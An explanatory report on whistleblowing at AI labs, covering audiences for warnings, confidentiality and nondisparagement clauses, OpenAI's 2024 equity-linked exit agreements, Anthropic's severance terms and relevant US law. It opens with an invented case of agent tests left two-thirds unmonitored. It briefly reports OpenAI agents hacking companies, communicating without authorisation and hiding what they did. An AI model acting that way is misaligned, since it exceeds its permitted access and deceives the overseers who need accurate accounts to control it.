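# What employees at AI labs can safely say about risk

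## Whom can an AI lab employee tell about a risk, and what might it cost?

Employees at AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often learn of a danger in a model before the public or any government does, because they build and test it. What they may say, and to whom, depends on their contracts, how the lab pays them, employment law, and how managers and colleagues react to bad news. Wide public interest in the subject dates from May 2024, when news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to accept broad restrictions on what they could say or lose equity they had already earned, as Bullock and Arnold recount in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025). A few weeks later, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*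 (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024).

The running example is an invented case. An engineer at an AI lab sets up tests of a new agent, a model that carries out long computer tasks by itself. The tests run overnight on machines with an internet connection. She notices that the monitoring software covers only about a third of the tests, and that nobody looks at the rest until morning, if at all. She thinks the model could break into an outside system in that time. The lab has never said publicly how it monitors its internal tests, and no law specifies how it must. She may be wrong, because another team might be watching the network.

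The engineer is fictitious, but her worry is reasonable in 2026. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents hacked into companies, communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to hide what they had done, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

### Six audiences

In order of their distance from her desk, the engineer could tell:

1. Her team. They know about the tests already, so she gives nothing away. They may also have chosen the monitoring setup themselves, and they share her deadline.
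2. A company-wide forum, such as an internal chat channel or an all-staff meeting. Someone there may know the answer. Senior managers read it too, with her name on the message.
3. Managers and the board. They can stop the tests.
4. An outside safety researcher, for example at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI. Such a person can judge whether the gap matters but cannot order anyone to close it.
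5. A government agency. An agency with the right powers can demand documents and impose penalties. Bullock and Arnold described the US government's powers to gather information on AI risks as almost nonexistent in mid-2025.
6. The press or the public. Nobody in this audience has to act, everybody can, and she cannot take the message back.

The third audience varies from lab to lab. In 2024, OpenAI pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and to a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and safety leaders, as Axios reported in *OpenAI insiders' call*. At Anthropic, a trust generally elects the majority of the board, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, so the engineer's complaint could reach people who do not gain directly from a fast release. Hilton and colleagues doubted that such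 special governance structures could outweigh the labs' financial incentives.

A written complaint to managers also changes the lab's legal position. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a paper on outside audits of the labs, warns that a review showing that a company knew of a potential harm and did not respond properly may help to establish negligence in a later lawsuit. The engineer's memo could be used in the same way. That risk might lead a careful manager to fix the gap, but another might prefer that she raise such concerns by phone to avoid a written record.

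The first three audiences are inside the company and the rest are outside it, and most people try the inside ones first. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), an organisation that supports insiders at AI companies, collected case studies from AI and the wider technology industry. In most of them, the person raised the concern internally, and outside reporting usually followed when that failed. The collection necessarily leaves out concerns that managers quietly dealt with, so it cannot show how often raising a concern internally works. AIWI also found that over the past twelve months, anonymous reports through journalists had far outnumbered open public disclosures.

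Many insiders overlook the fourth audience. They often tell AIWI that they can turn only to a journalist or a lawyer. AIWI's *Contact Hub*, a directory of support organisations, is meant to correct that belief. AIWI also runs Third Opinion, a service that puts an insider's question to independent experts in confidence and passes back their answers. The engineer could ask, without naming her lab, whether it is normal to leave two thirds of such tests unwatched. If the experts reassure her, she can drop the matter.

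### What the contracts forbid

Two contract terms govern what she may say beyond that boundary. A confidentiality agreement forbids revealing the company's non-public information. A nondisparagement clause forbids criticising the company, even with information that is true and public. People often confuse the two, partly because one document can contain both.

Suppose the engineer posts online, "Our next model finishes its safety tests in the second week of March." She has revealed something non-public but criticised nobody, so she has broken only a confidentiality agreement. If she instead posts, "This company's published safety reports are too thin to be worth reading," she reveals no secret, because anyone can download the reports, but she would break a nondisparagement clause. The statement she has in mind, that the lab is testing a model without adequate monitoring, would break both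 the confidentiality agreement and the nondisparagement clause.

Confidentiality agreements are partly legitimate, since a lab spends enormous sums on its models and rivals would like the technical details for free. Hilton and colleagues accept that trade secrets need protection, and Bullock and Arnold warn that too broad a whistleblower law could let disgruntled staff hand such secrets to competitors. The open letter's signatories object to broad agreements, which they wrote stop them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues." Such agreements leave employees only the first three audiences listed above.

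Vague confidentiality terms add to the pressure to stay silent. The engineer probably cannot tell from her contract whether the share of tests that the lab monitors is a trade secret or merely embarrassing, and a wrong guess could bring a lawsuit. Bullock and Arnold think that courts might well refuse to enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower, but that the threat of a suit could still discourage people. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* suggests that managers explain to staff exactly what their legal obligations are and how far the confidentiality agreements reach, which would cost very little.

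### The job, and what goes with it

Employees fear being sued less often than they fear being fired. Most employees in the United States work at will, so their employer can dismiss them at any time without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is not one the law forbids. The lab therefore does not have to show that the engineer was wrong about the monitoring, or even mention it. Google DeepMind's staff in London work under British law, which requires a fair reason for dismissal once someone has served a qualifying period.

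Even when a lab gives a reason for dismissing someone, outsiders can seldom check it. In October 2026, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed said the company had punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI replied that they had repeatedly violated policies on handling sensitive information, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for an investigation by METR and another research group, with OpenAI's permission. He wrote that the company told him verbally that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing.

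NPR's account of the dispute also illustrates two harms that no contract mentions, a damaged reputation and lost access. Jasmine Wang, another of the three, wrote that vague rumours meant to discredit them were now circulating inside OpenAI. Such rumours matter in a small field, where the engineer's next employer is likely to be another lab or a research group that depends on the labs for access. A manager can also move her to a different project without dismissing her. Her permission to read the test logs then lapses, and she can no longer see whether anyone closed the gap, or prove that it existed. Outsiders may lose access as well. Mikita Balesni, the third of the group, feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its relationship with METR.

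The consequences for the employee do not always get worse as the listener gets further from the lab. A confidential report to a government agency may have legal protection that a conversation with a friend at a nonprofit lacks, even though the agency is further away and can do the lab more harm.

### Equity that the employee cannot yet spend

For many employees, the largest sum at stake is their equity, a share in the company's value that they receive as part of their pay. Equity vests, meaning that employees earn it in portions by staying at the company. Under a common four-year schedule, they earn nothing until the end of the first year, when a quarter of the grant vests at once, and the rest vests in small, regular portions.

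If the engineer has a $2 million grant and has been at the lab for two and a half years, $1.25 million has vested on that schedule and $750,000 has not. If the lab dismisses her tomorrow, she loses the $750,000 under the ordinary terms of such a grant, and she can work that out without anyone threatening her. She ordinarily keeps the vested $1.25 million when she leaves. OpenAI broke with that custom by threatening a clawback in its exit papers, which means cancelling or taking back what an employee has already earned. Gantt's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* reports that one departing researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had about $1.7 million that depended on a nondisparagement agreement.

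Even vested equity may be hard to sell. Private companies' shares aren't listed on a stock exchange, and US securities law lets holders sell them to the public only after a registration or under a specific exemption, according to *Shares Eligible for Future Sale*, a model prospectus text from the law firm Cooley. Private companies commonly restrict private sales as well. That leaves tender offers, which are organised sales where holders can exchange their equity for cash, normally at a time and on terms the company sets. OpenAI held one worth $1.5 billion in 2024, one worth $6.6 billion in October 2025 and one worth about $7 billion in August 2026, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界, in *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备* (2026). In the latest sale, OpenAI itself bought the shares from current and former staff. An employee who quarrels with the company between tender offers is left with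 equity that is hard to sell, and the company has a large say in when they can sell it.

A stock-market listing loosens this dependence, though slowly. OpenAI's finance chief told staff in August that the company would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Anthropic listed in November 2026, when its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion in equity, or almost $44 million each on average (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That average is a poor guide to what a recent hire holds. Employees also could not sell most of their equity at once, because lock-up agreements bar insiders from selling for a set time after a listing. On the first day of trading, the agreements released at most 315 million shares held by staff, former staff, consultants and non-founder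 executives and directors, with further batches to follow from 15 December over the next year (MarketWatch, 2026, *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*). The price can change while employees wait to sell. The shares opened at $111.50 on listing and stood at $88.30 by the end of that week.

Equity can discourage a warning even when no contract clause connects the two. If the engineer's warning delays a release, her shares and her colleagues' shares may lose value. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* cites research that links collective rewards to dishonesty in groups, and suggests that a model's release or a rise in the company's market value could act as such a reward. This seems plausible, but the research comes from outside the AI labs and is not evidence about how their staff behave.

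### Illegal, broken promise, or lawful but dangerous

How exposed the engineer is also depends on what kind of concern she has. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a set of legislative proposals, lists three things that employers should not be able to stop staff from disclosing to the government: illegal conduct, violations of the company's public commitments, and significant risks to public welfare. The unwatched tests could fall under any of the three, depending on what else the lab has said and done.

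If the lab told investors that it monitors every test, knowing this was false, it may well have committed fraud, and she would be reporting illegal conduct. AI labs do face accusations of lawbreaking. Suchir Balaji, for example, accused OpenAI of violating US copyright law. If instead the lab had published a policy promising full monitoring and then failed to follow it, she would be reporting a broken promise. Whether that is also illegal depends on whether a statute binds the lab to its own policy. In the invented case, the lab promised nothing and broke no law, so her concern is a lawful but dangerous practice.

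The state of the law, rather than a count of complaints, suggests that this third kind is the common case in AI safety. Lawmakers have written few rules about how to train, test or guard an advanced model, so most ways of doing these things badly are legal. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, also observe that the risks are new and that legislation has not caught up. Bullock and Arnold draw a comparison with Napster, a file-sharing service founded in 1999. By the time the courts ruled its practices illegal, successors with slightly different technology had appeared, and the Supreme Court did not rule against those until 2005. AI models change much faster than file-sharing services did.

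Even conduct that sounds scandalous may be lawful. The lawyers Bullock and Arnold imagine a lab whose own evaluation shows that a new model can, with some coaxing, plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the lab adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could get around, releases the model, and misdescribes the test results in public. After a disaster, a prosecutor might find a broad criminal statute that applies. Before one, Bullock and Arnold consider the illegality of the lab's conduct "highly uncertain". They also doubt that an employee fired for telling the government would have had any legal recourse under the law as of mid-2025. California has since protected some reports of catastrophic danger, but only those made by a narrow group of staff.

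Traditional whistleblower law fits such a case badly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines whistleblower protections as safeguards for people who report "misconduct, illegal activities, fraud, or other wrongdoing", and a lab that monitors a third of its tests has not obviously done any of these. Some statutes also cover dangers, typically those that are "substantial and specific". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that this is hard to prove for AI, since the nature and timing of the risks are difficult to determine in advance and experts disagree about their size. The engineer knows the logs have a gap but can only guess what the model might do in it. Two colleagues could look at the same logs and put the chance of a break-in at one in a hundred and one in a million, and a night without a break-in would not show which estimate is right.

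## How did exit agreements tie silence to vested equity?

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. The promise was part of a general release, a document in which a departing employee gives up legal claims against the employer. Companies that want such a release normally offer severance, which is extra money for leaving. OpenAI offered no extra money and only let people who signed keep the equity they had already earned.

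Suppose the engineer with the unwatched tests worked at OpenAI and resigned in the spring of 2024 with her $1.25 million in vested equity.

### The papers, in the order she would have met them

Her equity would have been in units rather than ordinary shares. OpenAI's staff held these units through a holding company called Aestas, and the units entitled them to part of OpenAI's future profits. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) gave anyone who left 60 days to sign a general release in a form acceptable to the company. If they missed the deadline, they lost all their units, including vested ones, effective from the day they left.

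A new employee who read that line would have expected to give up the right to sue over past events, as a general release usually requires. Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who later broke the story, found nobody at OpenAI who had thought much about the line when they joined.

The engineer would have received a short letter on resigning. One sentence in that year's version (OpenAI, 2024) repeated the rule that holders of vested units had to sign a release within 60 days to keep them. The release followed as a separate document and did much more than waive claims.

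Under the waiver, she would have given up claims for wrongful termination, retaliation and whistleblowing, among many others. Another paragraph barred her from making disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to any third party in a way reasonably calculated to harm its reputation. It listed defamatory statements separately, so "disparaging" evidently covered true ones too. The ban had no end date. There were exceptions for court orders and for rights that the law does not let anyone sign away. She could still have given information to a government agency, but she could not safely have told an outside researcher or a reporter that the lab's monitoring was poor.

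The departing employee also had to keep the terms of the release secret "now and forever". She could show them only to her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, and if her husband mentioned them to a friend, she would be in breach. Because of this secrecy, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee had no complaints or had agreed not to voice them.

If OpenAI proved a breach, it could recover the equity, along with damages and its legal fees. A departing employee who signed could therefore still lose her equity if anything she later said breached the agreement.

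The letter allowed 60 days, but the release lapsed if she did not sign it within seven. Piper's second report, copied on the website North County Cruisers, describes two former employees who asked for more time. One asked for another week to review the papers, and a company representative replied that OpenAI required the signature within seven days. When the other asked for two more weeks, the representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity" and added that the company was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

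### Units that nobody could sell

OpenAI could also press people who refused to sign by excluding them from tender offers. After one former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI's next set of papers replaced the threat to cancel his units with a threat to make him ineligible for future tender offers, as Piper reported. He would still own the equity, but tender offers were the main way to turn it into money.

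The holding company's rules gave OpenAI the power to do this. Holders could not transfer units without the company's consent. The company also decided when tender offers took place, who could take part, how many units they could sell and at what price. It could buy out a former employee at any time for what it called fair market value, and that person would then miss any later rise in price. If it decided in good faith that someone's continued membership would materially harm its interests, it could remove that person and cancel their units. Former staff told Piper that a promise not to use one of these powers did little to reassure them, because the company had so many others.

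### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022, left in 2024 without signing the exit agreement. TIME put the equity at stake at about $2 million, while Gantt's figure was $1.7 million. Kokotajlo found it hard to value, but guessed that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

He wrote that he wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company in future, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say. His refusal left him free to give opinions on OpenAI based on public information, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still barred him from revealing what he had seen inside. People who were less sure that they would ever use that freedom had little reason to give up so much equity for it.

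### What the threat cost, carried out or not

In the following illustrative calculation, the engineer refuses to sign, and there is some chance that OpenAI cancels her $1.25 million. Her average loss is that chance multiplied by $1.25 million. The last column shows the most she would pay to eliminate the risk if, like Kokotajlo, she had 85% of her wealth in the units. Those amounts are based on logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics under which losing half of one's wealth hurts equally whether one is rich or poor.

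| Chance of clawback | Average loss | What she would pay to avoid the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $12,500 | $28,000 |
| 5% | $62,500 | $133,000 |
| 20% | $250,000 | $464,000 |
| 50% | $625,000 | $901,000 |

Suppose the freedom to criticise OpenAI is worth $50,000 to her. If she considers only the average loss, she signs if she thinks the chance of clawback is above 4%. If she is as cautious as the last column assumes, she signs at just under 2%. The $50,000 may well be too high, because if her criticism leads to safer models, nearly all the benefit goes to other people, while she bears the whole cost of refusing.

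Even if she had known that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested units, it would not have reassured her much. A company has no need to punish people who sign, so she could judge the risk of refusing only from what happened to others who refused. If ten people had refused before her and all had kept their units, the true chance of clawback could still have been as high as 26%, since at that rate all ten would escape about one time in twenty. A company can therefore silence hundreds of people with a threat it never carries out.

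It is unclear how many people the agreements silenced. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post from around the end of May 2024, listed over 500 former staff who might have signed, which is closer to an upper limit than an estimate. Several had gone on to work on AI policy or safety testing, including at the US and British governments' AI safety institutes. One former employee who signed, and later worked at METR, replied that fear of financial penalties had never affected any of their decisions. They had not considered that OpenAI could take the equity back, and had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. They had also received legal advice that the agreement as a whole was probably unenforceable.

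That is only one person's recollection, and someone who evaluates AI labs for a living has a reason to want to look independent. Still, the clause probably mattered most to people who read it closely and had a lot of unsold equity. Someone who had already sold, or who trusted the company to be reasonable, could sign without thinking much more about it.

### One week in May 2024

Piper's first report appeared on 17 May. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Piper wrote that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former staff from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. They could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign it or broke it.

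Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the next day. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes part of his statement. Altman wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity and said it should never have been there. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

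On 22 May Piper published a second report, with documents. Altman's signature appeared three times on the holding company's April 2023 agreement, which included the rule about cancelling units and the company's power over tender offers. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the exit letter. In a message to staff, which leaked to Vox, Kwon had written that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had caught it about a month earlier, and that he was to blame for how long it had gone on.

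Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know about the rule. They do not quite prove it, because chief executives sign long legal agreements without reading them closely, and the rule was one paragraph among many. Kwon's position is harder to explain, because the letter he signed was short and said in one plain sentence that the departing employee had to sign a release or lose the units. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the holding company's agreement without Altman's knowledge. Kwon apologised for the distress caused to staff but did not answer the question directly.

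OpenAI then conceded the main points. It said it had never taken away vested equity and never would, "even when people didn't sign the departure documents". It also said it would remove nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from existing ones. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports OpenAI wrote to former employees on 23 May that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. If that is accurate, Kokotajlo kept the equity he had been prepared to lose.

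No public evidence contradicts OpenAI's claim that it never took anyone's vested equity. But the claim doesn't cover access to tender offers. A former employee barred from every sale would still own all their units, so OpenAI could truthfully say it had taken nothing. Vox asked whether the company had barred former employees from sales or planned to. A spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been eligible to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that OpenAI did not expect that to change. The reply addressed the price but not whether OpenAI could exclude someone from a sale.

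### Who stayed bound

The release did not cover agreements in which "the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the person leaving. Senior people can often negotiate such an agreement, and both sides may want to keep it, since releasing only the employee would leave OpenAI unable to criticise someone who was free to criticise it. The exception therefore covered few people, but some of them knew the company very well. Piper later wrote that it applied to Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who left in May 2024, and probably to Anthropic's leaders, several of whom had come from OpenAI.

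For everyone else, the wording of the release caused confusion. Replies to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quote two versions of OpenAI's email. In one, the company said it did not intend to enforce the agreement. In the other, it released the person only from the nondisparagement and nonsolicitation terms, which left the duty of secrecy in place. Someone who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 received the second version and noticed that they could now criticise the company but still could not reveal that they had once promised not to. They asked the human resources department for permission to disclose the old clause, and got it. The former employee at METR raised another doubt, because the original agreement required both sides to sign any change and OpenAI had sent only an email.

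When the post first appeared, only five people had publicly said that OpenAI had released them. The post suggested that the emails might not have reached everyone. Piper disagreed and was confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone who signed after 2019, but thought that people who left before then had not reliably heard from the company. Most of those who did hear made no public comment.

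### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic had also used nondisparagement clauses, though it had not tied them to vested equity. This became public in the summer of 2024, when Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote that the company had asked departing staff to sign such clauses and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, replied publicly that the company had by default included standard nondisparagement terms in its severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had later decided that this conflicted with its mission, and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June.

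McCandlish also said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against someone who raised concerns about safety at the company. He regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" on whether signers could mention the clause. A former employee replied that their agreement had been clear and had explicitly forbidden them to discuss its existence or terms. Anthropic then said that it did not deny having offered confidential clauses, and that it would keep honouring its own obligations under existing agreements, such as mutual ones.

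Employees who refused to sign lost far less money at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, and those who decline it commonly give up some weeks' or months' pay that they had not yet earned. One startup founder in the discussion wrote that the template severance letters from a leading investor and a leading law firm had contained nondisparagement and secrecy clauses. Anthropic may therefore have started from a lawyer's standard form without anyone choosing to silence critics. The secrecy still misled outsiders, because until Habryka's post, someone who noticed that former Anthropic staff rarely criticised the company could not know that some had promised not to.

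McCandlish's promise not to enforce the clauses covered safety concerns. When someone asked whether Anthropic would still enforce them against other criticism, he did not give a definite answer. However, the company later released at least one former employee from the whole clause.

### Share sales since the clauses went

Public knowledge of the two companies' exit terms in 2025 and 2026 still comes mainly from what they said in 2024. Their share sales are better documented. Goldman (2024) reported in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* that OpenAI told staff in June 2024 that current and former employees would take part equally in its yearly tender offers. Earlier offers had made it harder for former staff to sell and had penalised those who joined competitors.

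The next sale, that December, was more open but still favored current employees. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of shares from about 400 current and former employees, who could each sell up to $10 million. If people wanted to sell more than SoftBank would buy, current employees came first, and former employees were guaranteed only $2 million each. This could have happened, since the eligible shares were worth $2 billion in total. The engineer, with $1.25 million, could have sold everything, but a former colleague with $8 million might have had to keep most of it and hope for an invitation to the next sale.

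Later sales were larger. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reported that in August 2025 current and former staff were planning to sell about $6 billion of shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. In one sale, about 600 people took part and roughly 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*. Several put their remaining shares into charitable funds, which the former employee at METR said OpenAI had not allowed some years before. In August 2026 OpenAI itself bought back shares at a price that valued it at $852 billion, 金融界 reported.

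Anthropic held an employee share sale earlier in 2026. Investors were reportedly willing to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of shares, but staff sold less, perhaps because some expected a better price after the stock-market listing. By June, OpenAI and Anthropic staff together had cashed out US$14 billion, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026).

These sales have weakened the old threat. A person who has sold $10 million of shares can afford to lose access to the next tender offer, and one who has sold everything has no equity left to lose. A public listing weakens the threat further. Google DeepMind's staff have long had that advantage because Google's parent company is listed. Anthropic's staff gained it in November 2026, subject to the lock-up agreements, and OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, as 李 reported in *IPO前再套现*.

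### The pressure that remains

Anyone who resigns still gives up their unvested equity. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned publicly in September 2026 that AI could wipe out humanity, resigned after four months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left with no equity because none vested until staff had stayed for six months. He could then say that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, although he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Some employers have shortened such waits because they compete for staff. OpenAI ended a vesting restriction for new hires in December 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

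People who keep their shares also have a stake in the price. If the engineer held her $1.25 million in a listed lab and her warning lowered its share price by 1%, she would lose $12,500. That equals her average loss from a 1% chance of clawback in the table above. She would lose this money even if the company treated her fairly, so no change to the exit papers could prevent it. She could avoid the loss by selling her shares before giving the warning, once any lock-up had ended.

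The former employee at METR thought that other pressures had mattered more than the nondisparagement clause. This person wrote that many researchers felt unable to share honest criticism of the labs beyond a few trusted people because of confidentiality agreements, the labs' informal power over them and their colleagues, and a wish to be seen as neutral experts. OpenAI's concession in May 2024 did not change any of these pressures. If the engineer had resigned a month later, she could have publicly called the company careless, but her confidentiality agreement would still have stopped her from saying that nobody watched two thirds of the tests.

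## Can a company lawfully forbid its staff to talk about risk?

A company can mostly forbid its staff to talk about risk, because the free-speech clause of the US Constitution restrains the government, not private employers. The company can make secrecy a condition of the job, and can sue or dismiss people who break it. Legislators and agencies have made exceptions to help prosecutors catch crimes, protect investors, let workers organise and stop employers from hiding harassment. They did not have AI in mind, but these exceptions determine most of what the engineer could safely say about the unwatched tests.

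### What a company may keep secret

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The parameters of an unreleased model easily qualify, as do most details of how a lab trained it. Confidentiality agreements usually cover much more than trade secrets.

The share of tests that the lab monitors is harder to classify. A rival could hardly make money from knowing that the figure is a third. A description of how the monitoring software works, and which machines it misses, is more likely to be a trade secret, and an attacker could use it too. So the engineer would take less risk if she said how many tests go unmonitored without explaining how the software works. The difference matters in California, because the state's main whistleblower statute does not protect employees who disclose trade secrets.

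### Reports of suspected lawbreaking

OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so California law covers many of their staff. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces, bars employers from making rules that prevent employees from reporting suspected violations of the law to government or law enforcement agencies, to anyone with authority over the employee, or to colleagues with the power to investigate or correct the violation. The section also forbids employers from retaliating against employees for raising a concern, because the employer thinks they may report something, or for refusing to take part in an illegal activity.

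The section protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation, even if she is mistaken. The California Supreme Court held in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* that it also protects a report to someone who already knows about the violation. That would matter to the engineer, whose manager probably knows that nobody watches the tests.

If the lab fired her, she would have to show only that her report contributed to the decision. A court could award her legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, in addition to other remedies. CalChamber's *Whistleblower Protections*, a guide for employers, says that firing her would probably be unlawful even without the statute, because it would violate public policy.

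The section does not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. It also does not apply to company rules that protect trade secrets, or to action against employees who break those rules. An engineer who reported fraud to the state's attorney general and attached the monitoring system's source code might therefore lose the section's protection.

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer is not liable under trade-secret law if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements, and those that don't cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from the employee in a federal trade-secret suit. However, the immunity does not stop the company from dismissing the employee, and it does not cover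 conversations with journalists.

### What a separation agreement cannot forbid

California also limits the separation agreements that people sign when they leave a company. Since 2022, section 12964.5 of the Government Code has barred employers from using these agreements to stop someone revealing unlawful acts in the workplace. Any nondisparagement clause must include a sentence preserving that right. The employer must also allow at least five business days to consult a lawyer, a requirement that OpenAI's seven-day deadline would barely have met.

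This protection does not depend on who is listening, so a former employee could speak to a reporter as freely as to a regulator. Legislators wrote it mainly for harassment and discrimination, but it also covers any other conduct that the person has reason to believe is unlawful. Under a related rule, an employer that settles a harassment or discrimination claim already before a court or agency can keep the amount secret, but not the facts of the claim.

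Neither rule would have helped a former OpenAI employee who only wanted to call the company reckless. Section 12964.5 also lets employers protect confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts.

### Labour law and its uncertain future

A much older federal law, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, protects some speech about conduct that is legal. Section 7 gives employees the right to act together over pay and working conditions. The law firm Thompson Coburn (2026) notes that it also applies in workplaces without a union. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, explains in *Concerted Activity* that employees may go together to a government agency or the media about problems at work. An employee acting alone can also be protected if they speak for others or try to start a group. Employees can lose the protection if they knowingly and maliciously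 lie, or if they publicly disparage the company's products without connecting the complaint to a labour dispute.

This protection is hard to apply to talk about AI risk. If the engineer and two colleagues tell a reporter that the lab expects them to check the night's logs after a full day's work, they are complaining about working conditions. If they say instead that the model could break into a hospital's network, they are criticising a product, and the Act probably does not protect them. They would be safer making both points together, although a company could argue that the complaint about hours was a pretext.

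The Act also limits exit agreements. In June 2020, a Michigan hospital permanently laid off a group of furloughed workers and offered them severance if they promised not to disparage the hospital and to keep the agreement secret from everyone except a spouse or professional adviser. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the NLRB ruled that merely offering such terms was unlawful, because people who need the money may feel they must give up their rights to get it.

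OpenAI's exit release contained a similar ban and a similarly short list of people the signer could confide in. It also withheld equity people had already earned, rather than extra pay. By the NLRB's reasoning, OpenAI probably broke the law each time it presented the release to an ordinary employee. The consequences would have been modest, because employees have only six months to file a charge and the NLRB cannot fine an employer.

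The Act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline, assign or direct others. It therefore does not protect the heads of safety teams, who may know the most about a lab's failings. The engineer is protected as long as she does not supervise anyone.

*McLaren Macomb* may not last. The law firm Fredrikson explains that a federal appeals court enforced the order against the hospital in 2024, but relied on the hospital's other violations without ruling on the new standard. According to Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026), two Republican members of the NLRB applied the decision in April 2026 only because they lacked the three votes needed to overturn it. An administrative judge relied on it again in May in a case against a company called Detrex.

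In August, the NLRB's top prosecutor announced in *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (Carey, 2026) that she had asked the board to overrule its current precedent on severance agreements. She told regional offices to keep applying it in the meantime. Under the test she wants, according to Dinsmore's *NLRB's General Counsel Highlights Current and Anticipated Precedential Challenges*, a severance agreement would be unlawful only if it explicitly waived Section 7 rights and the waiver was too broad. A general ban on disparagement, like OpenAI's, might well be lawful under that test. Republicans now have a 3–1 majority on the board, but the first precedent they reversed, on 23 September, concerned outbursts by workers, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

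### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

Employees of any rank can report possible violations of securities law to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. Its Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede such a report, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also covers private companies, since they can defraud the people who buy their shares. The SEC has penalised companies for the wording of their contracts alone. The first was the contractor KBR, which the SEC sanctioned in 2015 and which had agreed to rewrite its terms. J.P. Morgan paid $18 million in January 2024 over agreements with its clients.

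On 13 July, The Washington Post (2024) reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the SEC about the company's agreements and had followed it with a seven-page letter to the commissioners. According to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*, one of their main allegations was that the nondisparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. They also alleged that staff needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that the agreements improperly required staff to keep the terms secret. Staff also allegedly had to waive the SEC's whistleblower rewards, which can reach 30% of the penalties it collects in a large case.

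If the allegation is accurate, the consent requirement would do the most harm, because an employee who asks permission to report her employer reveals herself as a whistleblower before any agency has heard from her and gives the company time to prepare.

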